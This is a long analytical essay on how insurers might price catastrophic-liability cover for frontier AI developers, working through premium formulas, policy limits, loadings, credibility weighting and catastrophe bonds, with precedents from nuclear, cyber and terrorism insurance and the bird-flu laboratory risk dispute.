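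Tarashev and colleagues recommend using participation to set an actuarially fair premium for insurance against a systemic event, because it measures what the insurer should expect to pay for each bank. They recommend using contribution for rules meant to limit how much risk each bank adds. By the same reasoning, a private insurer of AI developers would start from the losses it expects to pay on each policy, while a government trying to make the whole industry safer would need something closer to the Shapley share. Even with perfect data, the two would probably charge A, B and C different amounts.

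## Turning a share of risk into a premium

The Shapley shares divide the whole $20 billion loss, but an insurer pays only up to a policy's limit. Suppose A, B and C each ask for a $500 million liability policy. Trout expects the market to fail beyond about that size. A's share of the full expected loss is $263.7 million a year, and B's and C's shares are $164.9 million each.

### What the limit leaves out

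A $20 billion loss is 40 times the $500 million policy limit, so the insurer would pay the full limit and its expected cost depends only on how often the policy pays. A's share of the yearly chance of a loss is 1.318 percentage points, so its policy costs the insurer an expected $6.6 million a year, one-fortieth of A's share of the full expected loss. The policies for B and C have an expected cost of $4.1 million a year each.

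The size of the disaster doesn't affect the insurer's expected cost once the loss reaches the policy limit. If the typical loss were $40 billion, A's share would double to $527 million, but its policy would still cost the insurer $6.6 million. If A found a way to shut down a misused model quickly and held any loss to $5 billion, it would prevent three-quarters of the expected harm attributed to it, or $198 million a year. The insurer would have no reason to lower the premium, because a $5 billion loss still uses up the whole policy.

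The limit also means that dividing the damages between developers does not divide the insurance payout. The $6.6 million is based on the assumption that when the shared weakness causes a loss, only one developer's policy pays, as it would if investigators traced the attack to a single model. If a court made all three developers share the damages equally, each would owe $6.7 billion and all three policies would pay in full. Any developer that owes more than 2.5 percent of a $20 billion loss uses up its $500 million limit.

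| Expected cost of the policies, $ million a year | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer pays for each shared event | 6.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 14.8 |
| All three pay for each shared event | 10.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 24.9 |

In the second case, an insurer that charged by Shapley share would collect $14.8 million for policies it should expect to cost $24.9 million. The right basis for the premiums would be the stand-alone contributions, which seemed to count the shared weakness three times. On that basis, A's policy costs a third more than B's instead of 60 percent more. The rest of this section uses the first row.

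### The formula, term by term

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for pricing AI cover:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

They wrote it for businesses that use AI agents, and several terms change their meaning when the customer is a frontier developer.

Severity is the cost of an incident. For ordinary incidents, Trout and colleagues would estimate it from past claims, including claims that did not involve AI, since a chatbot that copies a protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Red-teaming would show how bad the worst case could be, such as the most sensitive data an attacker can extract. No such test could distinguish a $20 billion disaster from a $200 billion one, but the insurer of a $500 million policy does not need to know, because it would pay $500 million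 either way. Severity is therefore the easiest term to fill in for a catastrophe, although it matters most to the public.

Probability is much harder to estimate. Until real claims data exist, Trout and colleagues suggest running a system through simulated work and counting its failures. That suits an agent that makes mistakes every week, but a catastrophe that happens on average once in 76 years, as A's annual probability of 1.318 percent implies, will not appear in the simulation. The insurer has to take the probability from a scenario model, which may be wrong by a factor of five.

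Nuclear insurers also had few large losses to learn from. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an actuarial paper from a time when insurers had less than 20 years' experience of reactors, adjusted rates with this formula:

rate adjustment = [normal losses + *Z* × large losses + (1 − *Z*) × expected large losses] ÷ total expected losses

Losses are fractions of the premium. *Z* is a credibility factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much actual large losses affect the rate. Suppose an insurer expects claims to take 60 percent of premiums, 40 for normal losses and 20 for large ones. Over the period, normal losses take only 30 percent and no large loss happens. If *Z* is 0.1, the adjustment is (0.30 + 0 + 0.18) ÷ 0.60, or 0.8, so rates fall by a fifth. Five-sixths of that cut comes from normal losses being lower than expected. A policy that covers only catastrophes has no normal losses, so a decade without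 a catastrophe would lower its price very little, however careful the developer had been.

Exposure is the amount of activity the policy covers. Insurers usually judge it by revenue, which Trout and colleagues consider crude because one company may use AI only to summarise documents while another of the same size lets agents serve all its customers. They would rather measure actual use, as vehicle insurers do with driving data, and have frontier developers supply the figures. A developer that buys the insurance itself would then be supplying the data that sets its own premium. Some risks also do not grow with use. Suppose half of the 1 percent chance of a loss through A's own fault comes from misuse, which rises in proportion to sales, and half from theft of the weights, which does not. If sales tripled, the chance would rise to 2 percent, but a formula that multiplied the whole risk by use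 would give 3 percent.

For system features, Trout and colleagues draw on property insurance in fire-prone areas, where underwriters consider the slope of the land, the usual wind, the brush near a house and what the house is made of. Similarly, an AI insurer could charge less for a defence that strictly separates an agent's instructions from the data it reads than for a filter that a creative attacker might get past. Property insurers can compare many burned houses to see how much each feature matters, but an AI insurer would be guessing at the size of each discount. It would also count a safeguard twice if it gave a discount for it after estimating A's probability from tests with the safeguard switched on.

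The sector term raises the price for an agent that works in a bank and lowers it for one that tracks a shop's stock. Frontier developers sell to both sectors, so the term is close to 1 for all of them and does little to distinguish A from B.

The remaining terms are the accumulation loading, which Trout and colleagues consider the most uncertain, and the profit margin, which must also cover expenses because the formula has no separate term for them. If expenses and profit take 30 percent of the premium, and exposure, features and sector are all set to 1, then A's price is $6.6 million × loading ÷ 0.7. Insurers quoted Trout 6 to 10 percent of the limit, which is $30 million to $50 million here. To reach that range, the loading would have to be between 3.2 and 5.3, so most of A's premium would come from a multiplier that nobody knows how to calculate.

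### How loading hides the difference between developers

Insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of their premiums in claims, according to Trout. On that basis, A's policy would cost $11 million to $16.5 million a year, or 2.2 to 3.3 percent of the limit. At the same payout rates, quotes of 6 to 10 percent would imply a 2.4 to 6 percent yearly chance of a full payout. But a buyer can't tell how much of the price reflects that chance and how much insurers added because they don't know the risk.

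Catastrophe bonds show the loading more openly. The developer pays investors a yearly coupon, which works like a premium, on the fund that they stand to lose. AI Frontiers estimates the coupon as

coupon = expected loss + multiple × expected loss

with an expected loss of 2 percent of the fund a year and a multiple of 4 to 6. The result is 2 + 4 × 2, or 10 percent, at the low end and 2 + 6 × 2, or 14 percent, at the high end. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million.

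The proposal takes its multiple from past catastrophe bonds, which paid about 2 to 5 times the expected loss, with more for new or poorly modelled risks. Investors usually count the whole coupon in the multiple, and by that measure the proposed coupon is 5 to 7 times the expected loss, so it is more expensive than the comparison suggests. Investors do have a reason to ask for more, because a disaster big enough to trigger the bond would probably also lower the price of AI shares. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers had assumed, but it might just as easily be a sign that investors could not judge the danger.

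Raising the multiple from 4 to 6 increases the price by 40 percent. A's expected loss is 60 percent higher than B's, so uncertainty about the multiple is two-thirds as large as the difference the price is supposed to reflect. The table applies several loadings to the $500 million policies.

| Yearly price, $ million | A | B | A pays more by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss only | 6.6 | 4.1 | 60% |
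| Multiple of 4 for both | 33.0 | 20.6 | 60% |
| Multiple of 6 for both | 46.1 | 28.9 | 60% |
| Multiple of 4 for A, 6 for B | 33.0 | 28.9 | 14% |
| The same $33 million loading for both | 39.6 | 37.1 | 7% |

The fourth row could arise if A opened its records to auditors and B did not. Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward that kind of access with meaningfully lower premiums, and it does make A's risk easier to estimate. But B, the safer company, would lose most of its advantage.

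The last row is perhaps the most realistic for a new market. Much of the loading pays for things that have little to do with any one developer, such as the capital needed for a year in which all three policies pay and the insurer's general ignorance of AI disasters. An insurer that adds the loading as a fixed amount charges A and B almost the same, even if it has measured each company's risk perfectly. Something similar happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Trout reports that the premium for each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers had reassessed the risk of terrorism in general, and probably little of the increase reflected anything particular to O'Hare.

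### Discounts in nuclear and cyber insurance

Trout and colleagues think AI insurers should vary their prices as other insurers do. They report that nuclear insurers' premiums differ by up to about 40 percent depending on what engineers find at a plant, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication, software that detects intruders and reliable backups. B's expected cost is 37 percent below A's, a gap that the nuclear range would just cover but the cyber discount would not. If one developer's safeguards failed six times as often as another's, as in the payment-system example with X and Y, the safer company would deserve a price 83 percent lower, which is far more than either range allows.

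They credit the nuclear figure to Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023), a history of how the American government, insurers and power companies came to share the risk of nuclear accidents. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers the plants, inspects each site and sets an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium.

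The cyber figure has weaker support. Trout and colleagues cite two academic papers from 2019 and a company announcement. One paper is mainly a theoretical model of when an insurer should check, after an attack, whether a customer lied about its security to get a discount. The other examines how American insurers calculate cyber premiums. The announcement, from the insurer Coalition, describes credits for customers who pay a specialist firm to monitor their networks. The 25 and 40 percent figures are also both maximums, and an insurer could advertise a large discount that hardly any customer receives.

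A large percentage discount on a premium can save little money. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners buy $500 million of private liability cover. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2 percent of the limit, compared with the 6 to 10 percent quoted for AI. A 40 percent discount would save the owner $440,000, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns in 11 hours. The saving might pay for an extra inspection but would not persuade an owner to shut the reactor for a week of repairs.

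The private policy also covers only the first $500 million, about 3 percent of the more than $16 billion available after an accident. Most of the rest would come from the plant operators collectively. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016), a post on an environmental law blog, argues that because the law caps operators' liability and pools their risks, no operator has an incentive to consider the cost of hazards particular to its own plant. That is too strong for the private policy, where inspectors' findings affect the price, but it is a fair criticism of the pool.

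### When a developer would respond

AI cover would be much more expensive than nuclear cover, so the same percentage discount would save more. On a $500 million policy priced at 6 to 10 percent of the limit, a 25 percent discount saves $7.5 million to $12.5 million a year and a 40 percent discount saves $12 million to $20 million. Anthropic's reported revenue is about $90 million a day, so even the largest of these savings equals little more than five hours of revenue.

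Safety work often takes a developer time as well as money. Suppose a new model would raise a company's sales by 5 percent, or $4.5 million a day at Anthropic's scale. Delaying its release two weeks for more testing would lose the company $63 million in sales. The company would save part of that by not having to run the model, but it could lose more if customers switched to a rival and stayed there. A $20 million discount covers the sales lost in four or five days, so it would mostly encourage measures that don't delay a release, such as better monitoring.

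The premium is also only part of what a developer stands to lose. If A halves the chance of a loss through its own fault, the chance of a payout on its policy falls by about 0.49 percentage points. The saving depends on the loading and on how much of the remaining $19.5 billion A could be made to pay:

| A's yearly saving from halving its own fault, $ million | A could pay the whole $20 billion | A has $1 billion in assets |
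|---|---|---|
| Premium, at expected loss only | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Premium, with a multiple of 4 to 6 | 12 to 17 | 12 to 17 |
| Uninsured damages | 96 | 5 |

For a rich developer, uninsured damages are by far the larger reason to be careful, and the policy adds little unless the developer's managers ignore remote dangers. For a poor developer, the premium is the main reason. A heavy loading makes cover expensive but strengthens the incentive for both, as long as the insurer applies it as a multiple of the developer's own risk. With a fixed loading, A would save only the $2.5 million in the first row.

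Developers would also need to know how much a safeguard would lower their premium before deciding whether to adopt it. Trout and colleagues recommend listing a discount for each safeguard, so that customers can work out which ones would save more than they cost. They suggest annual audits in two rounds, with time for repairs in between, and frequent retesting, perhaps every quarter. Customers that did not make the repairs could face a higher premium or lose their cover. If premiums changed only at yearly renewal, a developer that rushed out a model in February might not pay more for it until the following January.

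Evidence on whether insurance makes companies more careful is mixed, and little of it concerns discounts. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which the cyber losses of insured companies rose by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250 percent. The figures come from Allianz, which sells cyber insurance, and the companies that bought insurance may already have been more careful. Cyber insurers also turn applicants away and require certain protections, so any real effect may have come from those practices rather than from their prices.

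If the law required frontier developers to carry insurance, refusing cover would put much more pressure on them than offering a discount. A developer of Anthropic's size would lose $90 million in sales each day it could not operate, so it would probably accept almost any reasonable condition. Trout suggests that insurers could make particular protections against prompt injection a condition of cover. But a refusal based on a faulty test would cost a careful developer just as much, so an insurer would need much better evidence to refuse cover than to add a surcharge.

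## Checking whether the prices track real risk

A car insurer that charges young drivers too little finds out within a year or two, because it pays them more in claims than it collects in premiums. The usual test is the loss ratio, which is the claims paid over a period divided by the premiums earned. Trout treats a ratio above 90 percent as a sign that the price was too low or claims were unusually heavy, and one below 40 percent as a sign that the price was too high.

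The loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums collected, is almost useless for checking the price of catastrophe cover. Suppose an insurer charges developer A $33 million a year for a $500 million policy. The loss ratio is zero in a year without a disaster and about 1,500 percent in a year with one. Over 20 years the insurer collects $660 million, so the ratio is zero with no claims, 76 percent with one and 152 percent with two. If A's yearly chance of a claim is 1.318 percent, as the insurer believes, the chance of 20 years without a claim is 77 percent. If the true yearly chance is twice that, the chance of 20 years without a claim is still 59 percent. Either way, the insurer will most likely see a ratio of zero and conclude that it has been charging too much.

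### Ten years without a loss

Suppose a developer's yearly chance of a catastrophic loss is either 0.5 percent or 1 percent, and ten years pass without one. The chance of ten such years is 0.995¹⁰, or 95.1 percent, at the lower risk and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, at the higher, a ratio of only 1.05. An insurer that began by thinking the two risks equally likely would now put the probability of the lower one at 51 percent.

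The loss-free record would have to last about 218 years to favour the lower risk by a factor of 3, since (0.995 ÷ 0.99)²¹⁸ ≈ 3. That would raise the 51 percent to 75. Five developers could together accumulate 218 years of experience in 44 years, but their combined record would show only the industry's average risk. Even a catastrophe would not settle whether a developer's annual risk was 0.5 or 1 percent, because a loss is only twice as likely at the higher rate.

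Actuaries would use a credibility factor, like the *Z* in the nuclear insurers' formula, to weigh a customer's own record against the group's average. The standard way to calculate it is

*Z* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of years on record, and *k* is the variance of a single customer's results from year to year, which reflects luck, divided by the variance of the true risks between customers. Suppose developers' yearly risks average 0.75 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. The first variance is about 0.00744 and the second is 0.00000625, so *k* is 1,190. Ten years of record then get a weight of 10 ÷ (10 + 1,190), or 0.83 percent.

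A developer with ten clean years would see its estimated risk fall from 0.75 to 0.744 percent, which lowers the expected cost of a $500 million policy by about $31,000 a year. A developer that had one catastrophe in the ten years would see its estimate rise to 0.83 percent, an increase of about a tenth after the insurer had paid out $500 million. Any real insurer would react more strongly, but it would be reacting to what investigators found out about the developer, since the loss alone justifies little more than this increase.

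The weight stays small even if developers differ much more. If their true risks have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, as large as the average, ten years of data get a weight of 7 percent. To use the formula, the insurer also needs to know how much developers' true risks vary, which is what it is trying to learn.

### Watching something more frequent

Catastrophes are too rare to test a price against, so an insurer has to track more frequent events and assume that they rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe. Near misses are the obvious choice. If one developer has ten a year and another has five, a few years of records will usually show which has more. But the yearly chance of a catastrophe also depends on how likely each near miss is to become one. If one near miss in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe at the first developer and one in 250 does at the second, the second has the higher yearly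 risk, 2 percent compared with 1 percent, despite having fewer near misses.

*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* describes 639 reports of releases of dangerous germs and toxins that US authorities received between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of them involved an infection acquired in the laboratory, and none of these infections caused a death or spread to anyone else. With no spread in 11 cases, the chance that an infection spreads could still be as high as 24 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The hundreds of reports helped estimate how often releases cause infections, but gave little evidence of how often infections spread, which matters most for a pandemic. An AI developer's incident count also depends on how hard the developer looks for incidents and which ones it chooses to report.

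Smaller claims are harder to hide, because victims report them. But to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from them, an insurer has to extend a curve far beyond its data. Suppose a developer causes ten losses a year above $1 million and one above $10 million. If losses keep getting ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion is 0.1 percent. If they get 6.3 times rarer instead, the chance is 0.63 percent, and if they get 16 times rarer, it is 0.016 percent. A few years of small claims could easily be too little data to distinguish these curves, even though their estimates for a loss above $10 billion differ fortyfold. The curve also assumes that large losses are bigger versions of small ones, but a chatbot giving a wrong refund has little in common with the theft of a model.

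Claims records also go out of date. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and that actuarial models will therefore always lag behind. At that rate, claims from three years ago would involve agents whose longest tasks were about 500 times shorter than those of current agents.

Forecasts can supply evidence faster than claims do. Suppose two modelling firms each predict whether outside testers will get past each of 50 new safeguards within a month. One firm gives every safeguard a 10 percent chance of failing, the other gives 40 percent, and 15 of the 50 fail. If the failures are independent, that result favours the second firm by more than 700 to 1, whereas ten loss-free years gave a factor of 1.05. An insurer could use such contests to choose which firm's catastrophe model to trust. But the result shows only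 that the second firm is better at predicting safeguard failures. It may be bad at predicting what an attacker does next, which no contest tests. If premiums depended on the forecasts, developers would also have a reason to train against the testers' favourite methods.

Comparing several catastrophe models takes little work and exposes careless mistakes. Trout collected seven estimates of the cost of a cyber catastrophe, ranging from about $24 billion to $1.1 trillion. Much of the gap comes from definitions, since some count insured losses in one country and others count five years of lost economic growth. He thinks the remaining gap may be no more than a factor of ten. Two estimates of insured losses in the United States, from 2019 and 2023, were $23.8 billion and $30 billion. Their agreement is reassuring only if the modellers worked separately, because modellers who bought the same data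 and interviewed the same experts could share the same error.

Investors in catastrophe bonds lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to assess it carefully. But the return they demand reflects both their estimate of the risk and the extra return they want for bearing it. If a developer's bond pays 12 percent a year and investors want five to seven times the expected loss, the implied yearly chance of losing everything is between 1.7 and 2.4 percent. A fall in AI shares could make investors nervous and raise the coupon without any change in the developer's safety. The gap between two developers' bonds is more informative, because a general scare affects both. But investors know mostly what developers publish, and if they priced the bonds from the same safety index that the insurer used, the bond prices would not be an independent check on the index.

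### The record on new catastrophes

Trout reviewed how well insurers handled four catastrophic risks that were once new to them. He concludes that they cope well with "known unknowns", dangers they recognise but can't measure precisely, and fail badly with "unknown unknowns", dangers they haven't thought of.

Trout's first example of success is cyber insurance. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, but the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4 percent. Trout describes pricing in this market as generally on target, though by his own standard a ratio that low suggests overcharging. Among the insurers that write the largest and most complicated policies, only about the worst 5 percent had loss ratios above 100 percent between 2015 and 2017. Their ratios rarely went much above 130 percent and usually recovered within two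 years.

Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised premiums quickly. Trout blames the pandemic, which moved employees onto poorly protected home computers and made frightened people easier to deceive. He therefore counts the losses as a failure to price pandemics rather than cyber risk. His explanation fits the later return to normal ratios, but a customer who wanted to know whether insurers could price cyber risk would count those years too. Trout adds that the profits owe something to exclusions and low limits for catastrophic events, so the record is only partly evidence of how well insurers price catastrophic risk.

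Life insurers came through the pandemic fairly well because they had modelled epidemics for years and European solvency rules required them to hold capital for one. Insurers that covered businesses against interruption lost heavily. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and courts ruled against many that believed their policies excluded pandemics.

Of the four, only nuclear insurance offers direct evidence that insurers can distinguish between individual customers. American Nuclear Insurers' safety ratings of individual plants correlate with the regulator's reports and with an index that the industry's own safety institute usually keeps private. This shows that the three organizations tend to agree about which plants are badly run, but there have been too few meltdowns to check whether their assessments predict them.

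Trout also cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from the premiums and found that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years. The latest official estimate at the time, from the Rasmussen Report, was one in 20,000, and a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. The 1981 result depends on how much of the premium was loading, the amount charged above expected loss. If insurers had been charging five times their expected loss and the study had missed this, the figure would fall to one in 2,000, which is still ten times the official estimate. The study also appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so the insurers' assumption may have owed as much to that accident as to foresight.

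Terrorism insurance is the clearest case of prices failing to track risk. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Firms have since built models of terrorism risk, and underwriters say privately that they doubt the models but prefer them to having none.

This last case makes Trout's distinction less useful as a guide to the future. Insurers knew about terrorism in 2001, and had hardly reacted to earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had not imagined an attack on the scale of that year's. An insurer has to sort its risks before losses occur, without the hindsight that makes it easy to class every failure as an unknown unknown. An AI insurer would list biological misuse and mass cyberattack as known dangers, but before July it would probably have missed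 break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

### The dispute over bird flu laboratories

The closest precedent for pricing one organisation's catastrophic risk without any past catastrophes to learn from comes from virology. In 2012 several groups, including Ron Fouchier's at the Erasmus MC hospital in Rotterdam, reported that they had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such "gain-of-function" experiments would help countries prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared an accident could start one. In October 2014 the United States paused funding for the work. Two groups of scientists then tried to estimate the risk from a single laboratory.

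Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used accident reports to estimate the risk of a laboratory starting a pandemic. Workers in American biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest grade, had caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infected worker would start uncontrolled spread, which gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each laboratory each year. They wrote that, among other reasons, this might be too high because most such laboratories take extra precautions, or too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories of other grades.

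Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, took the same accident reports and adjusted them for his own laboratory. He calculated that it would have an infection less than once in a million years and an infection that spread less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Each of his steps accounts for part of that, and Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), disputed every one:

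| Fouchier's step | Divides the risk by | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, of which there were none, and counts per worker | 14 | Drops the bacterial infections but keeps the bacterial laboratories' years |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The accident record already reflects vaccines for many germs |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The record reflects these too, and a new strain may resist them |
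| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Nearer 5 to 8, if the treatment works and comes early |
| Quarantine | 100 | Works only if somebody notices the exposure |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were meant to help predict human pandemics |

Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that better laboratories deserve some credit and said impartial assessors should decide how much. They also pointed out that Fouchier, having observed zero infections, had set the upper limit on the infection rate at 1/*n* instead of the usual 3/*n*. Most awkwardly for Fouchier, they cited his own earlier description of his strain as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

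Another weakness is multiplying the safeguards' effects together, because drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in 20 goes unnoticed, the two measures together cut the risk about 19-fold, not the 500-fold that comes from multiplying 5 by 100. Unnoticed exposures can defeat several safeguards at once, and they do happen. In three accidents at America's Centers for Disease Control in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless, and the laboratory's sealed cabinets could not protect the people who received it.

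Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, extended the question from one laboratory to 30 laboratories over ten years. The chance of at least one escape is 45 percent if each laboratory's annual risk is 0.2 percent, 6 percent if it is 0.02 percent, which was Klotz's guess for a very careful laboratory, and 0.03 percent at Fouchier's figure. Klotz argued that even a 0.03 percent chance was too dangerous. He gave an escape a 10 percent chance of starting a pandemic that killed 140 million people, which makes 4,200 expected deaths. But this calculation uses Fouchier's figure for infections and not his figure for spread. With both, the expected toll is about one death. Fouchier replied that Klotz had given no scientific basis for adjusting the numbers to a laboratory's safeguards, which he called the key challenge in the debate.

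*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a government-commissioned assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. That is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply for a dozen or more laboratories, but roughly 50,000 to 2.5 million times higher than Fouchier's upper figure implies for the same number. The assessment's estimate also comes from a model, and actual events can provide little evidence for choosing between the estimates. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories doing such work in 2017. Ten years without any of the 14 causing a pandemic would be only 1.15 times as likely under Fouchier's figure as under the highest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

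An AI developer would argue much as Fouchier did. It might say that its filters stop 99 percent of misuse and its monitoring catches 99 percent of the rest, so its risk is 10,000 times lower than the industry's record suggests. The insurer would have to decide how much of this to believe, and that decision could affect the price more than everything else.

### The proposal to insure risky experiments

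In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed adding the expected harm from a dangerous experiment to its cost. Gryphon had estimated the risks in numbers but described the benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. Grant committees already weigh uncertain scientific benefits against definite costs. If the cost of a dangerous project included its risk to the public, a committee could judge it like any other, and scientists would have a reason to look for safer methods.

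The price of a laboratory's risk could be set in two ways. A law could make laboratories liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance, with a cap on liability because no insurer could pay for a pandemic. Or a public body could estimate the expected damage and charge the laboratory that amount. The insurance approach needs a clear rule on fault. When foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright site in England in 2007, prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and governments bore the cost.

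*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version, acknowledges that insurers might refuse to offer cover, since the losses could bankrupt them and the market might be too small to pay for the modelling. It suggests that governments could subsidise the models. For deliberate misuse, where tracing a disaster to one project would be hard, it prefers a public assessor, but warns that politics could distort the assessor's figures, whereas insurers have money at stake. That financial stake is a weak check on prices for the rarest events. An insurer that had underestimated A's risk by half would still have a 59 percent chance of 20 profitable years, and by then the managers who set the price might have retired.

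The dispute over Fouchier's laboratory shows how heavily the proposal depends on an accurate risk estimate. If a pandemic would kill 140 million people and each life is valued at $10 million, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would add between $140 billion and $1.4 trillion a year to the cost of one laboratory's work, which would end the research. Fouchier's estimate would add at most about $42,000, a negligible part of the budget.

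Farquhar and colleagues recognized that if accidents raised laboratories' premiums, laboratories would be discouraged from reporting them. They suggest leaving recent accidents out of a public assessment, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums because of them. Either rule would protect reporting, and modellers could still use the reports to estimate the risk of the whole field. But the insurer would have to ignore the most frequent evidence it has about each laboratory, so a laboratory with many near misses would pay no more because of them than one with few.

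They also suggest that an assessor could save paperwork by sorting similar projects into broad categories and setting one cost for each. A laboratory with sealed cabinets might then pay the same as one without them.

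## Charging developers when their risks cannot be told apart

Cyber insurers have had more than 20 years to learn which of their customers are careful, and most still set prices by revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same (*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025). A cyber insurer typically asks on a questionnaire whether the customer encrypts its data, installs updates and uses multi-factor authentication. A company can truthfully say yes to all three even if it has encrypted its data badly or left some old accounts unprotected. Closer inspection costs money, and an insurer that insists on it may lose customers to one that doesn't. As a result, spending more on security often doesn't change a company's premium.

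The insurers' claims records don't help much either. The lawyers they hire after an incident sometimes prefer that nobody record which safeguards were in place, because victims could use the record in court. Insurers also failed to foresee the ransomware claims that drove up losses and premiums around 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that experts agree on little about how to make AI safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. They also note that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. They want governments to require audits and incident reports now instead of waiting for insurers, though they admit that regulators would have similar trouble choosing safeguards.

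Trout accepts that insurers may not be able to price each company's technology. But he distinguishes activity, such as how many miles somebody drives, from care, such as how cautiously they drive each mile. He believes that competition for market share makes developers release products faster and more widely than is good for society. A crude price would correct this excess activity, because it still rises with activity.

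### A careful and a careless developer

In the running example, A's own faults cause expected harm of $200 million a year and B's cause $100 million. Suppose each uses 100 units of computing power and risk rises in proportion to use. A unit then adds $2 million of expected harm at A and $1 million at B. The most profitable unit earns its developer about $5 million, each further unit earns $50,000 less, and the hundredth earns nothing. A developer charged per unit stops when the next unit would earn less than the charge.

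An insurer or government that knows only the average would charge both developers $1.5 million a unit.

| | Units used by A | Units used by B | Expected harm, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Same charge for both | 70 | 70 | 210 |
| Charge equal to each one's risk | 60 | 80 | 200 |
| Charge equal to each one's risk, and A adopts B's safeguards | 80 | 80 | 160 |

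The crude charge prevents $90 million of harm, and an accurate one prevents only $10 million more as long as neither developer changes its safeguards. So Trout is right about activity. But if A could match B's safeguards for $30 million a year, it would do so under the accurate charge, because its profit before that cost would rise by $70 million. Under the crude charge, A would gain nothing by matching them, and B would have no reason to keep paying for its own. If B dropped its safeguards, the expected harm would be $280 million, only slightly less than with no charge.

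The crude charge also has to be right on average. If the estimate of total risk is a fifth of the true figure, which is quite possible for a scenario model, the charge is $0.3 million a unit. Each developer then uses 94 units, and the expected harm falls only to $282 million.

### Choosing a proxy

When a developer's own record deserves a credibility weight of less than 1 percent, nearly all of its price comes from the industry's average risk and the rule for dividing it. The simplest rule is equal shares. Otherwise an insurer needs a proxy, an easily checked quantity that it uses in place of risk. Suppose that A and B each use 40 percent of the industry's computing power and C uses 20 percent, while B has 80 percent of all customer use and the other two have 10 percent each. The total expected loss of $593.5 million a year could then be split in these ways:

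| $ million a year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares | 263.7 | 164.9 | 164.9 |
| Equal shares | 197.8 | 197.8 | 197.8 |
| Computing power | 237.4 | 237.4 | 118.7 |
| Customer use | 59.4 | 474.8 | 59.4 |

Charging every developer an equal share requires only a list of developers and an estimate of their total risk. But a new company would pay as much as the largest one, which would discourage competition. With three developers, one that became safer would keep only a third of the benefit, and only if somebody noticed the improvement and recalculated the total.

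Computing power is fairly easy to verify from chips and electricity bills, but its connection to risk weakens as training methods improve. Trout therefore proposes charging for "effective compute", the number of calculations multiplied by an efficiency factor that a government agency estimates. If methods became three times as efficient in a year and the agency didn't update the factor, the charge on an equally capable model would fall by two-thirds. The agency would also struggle to estimate the efficiency of methods that companies keep secret. And a charge on all computing power would raise the bill of a developer that ran more safety tests.

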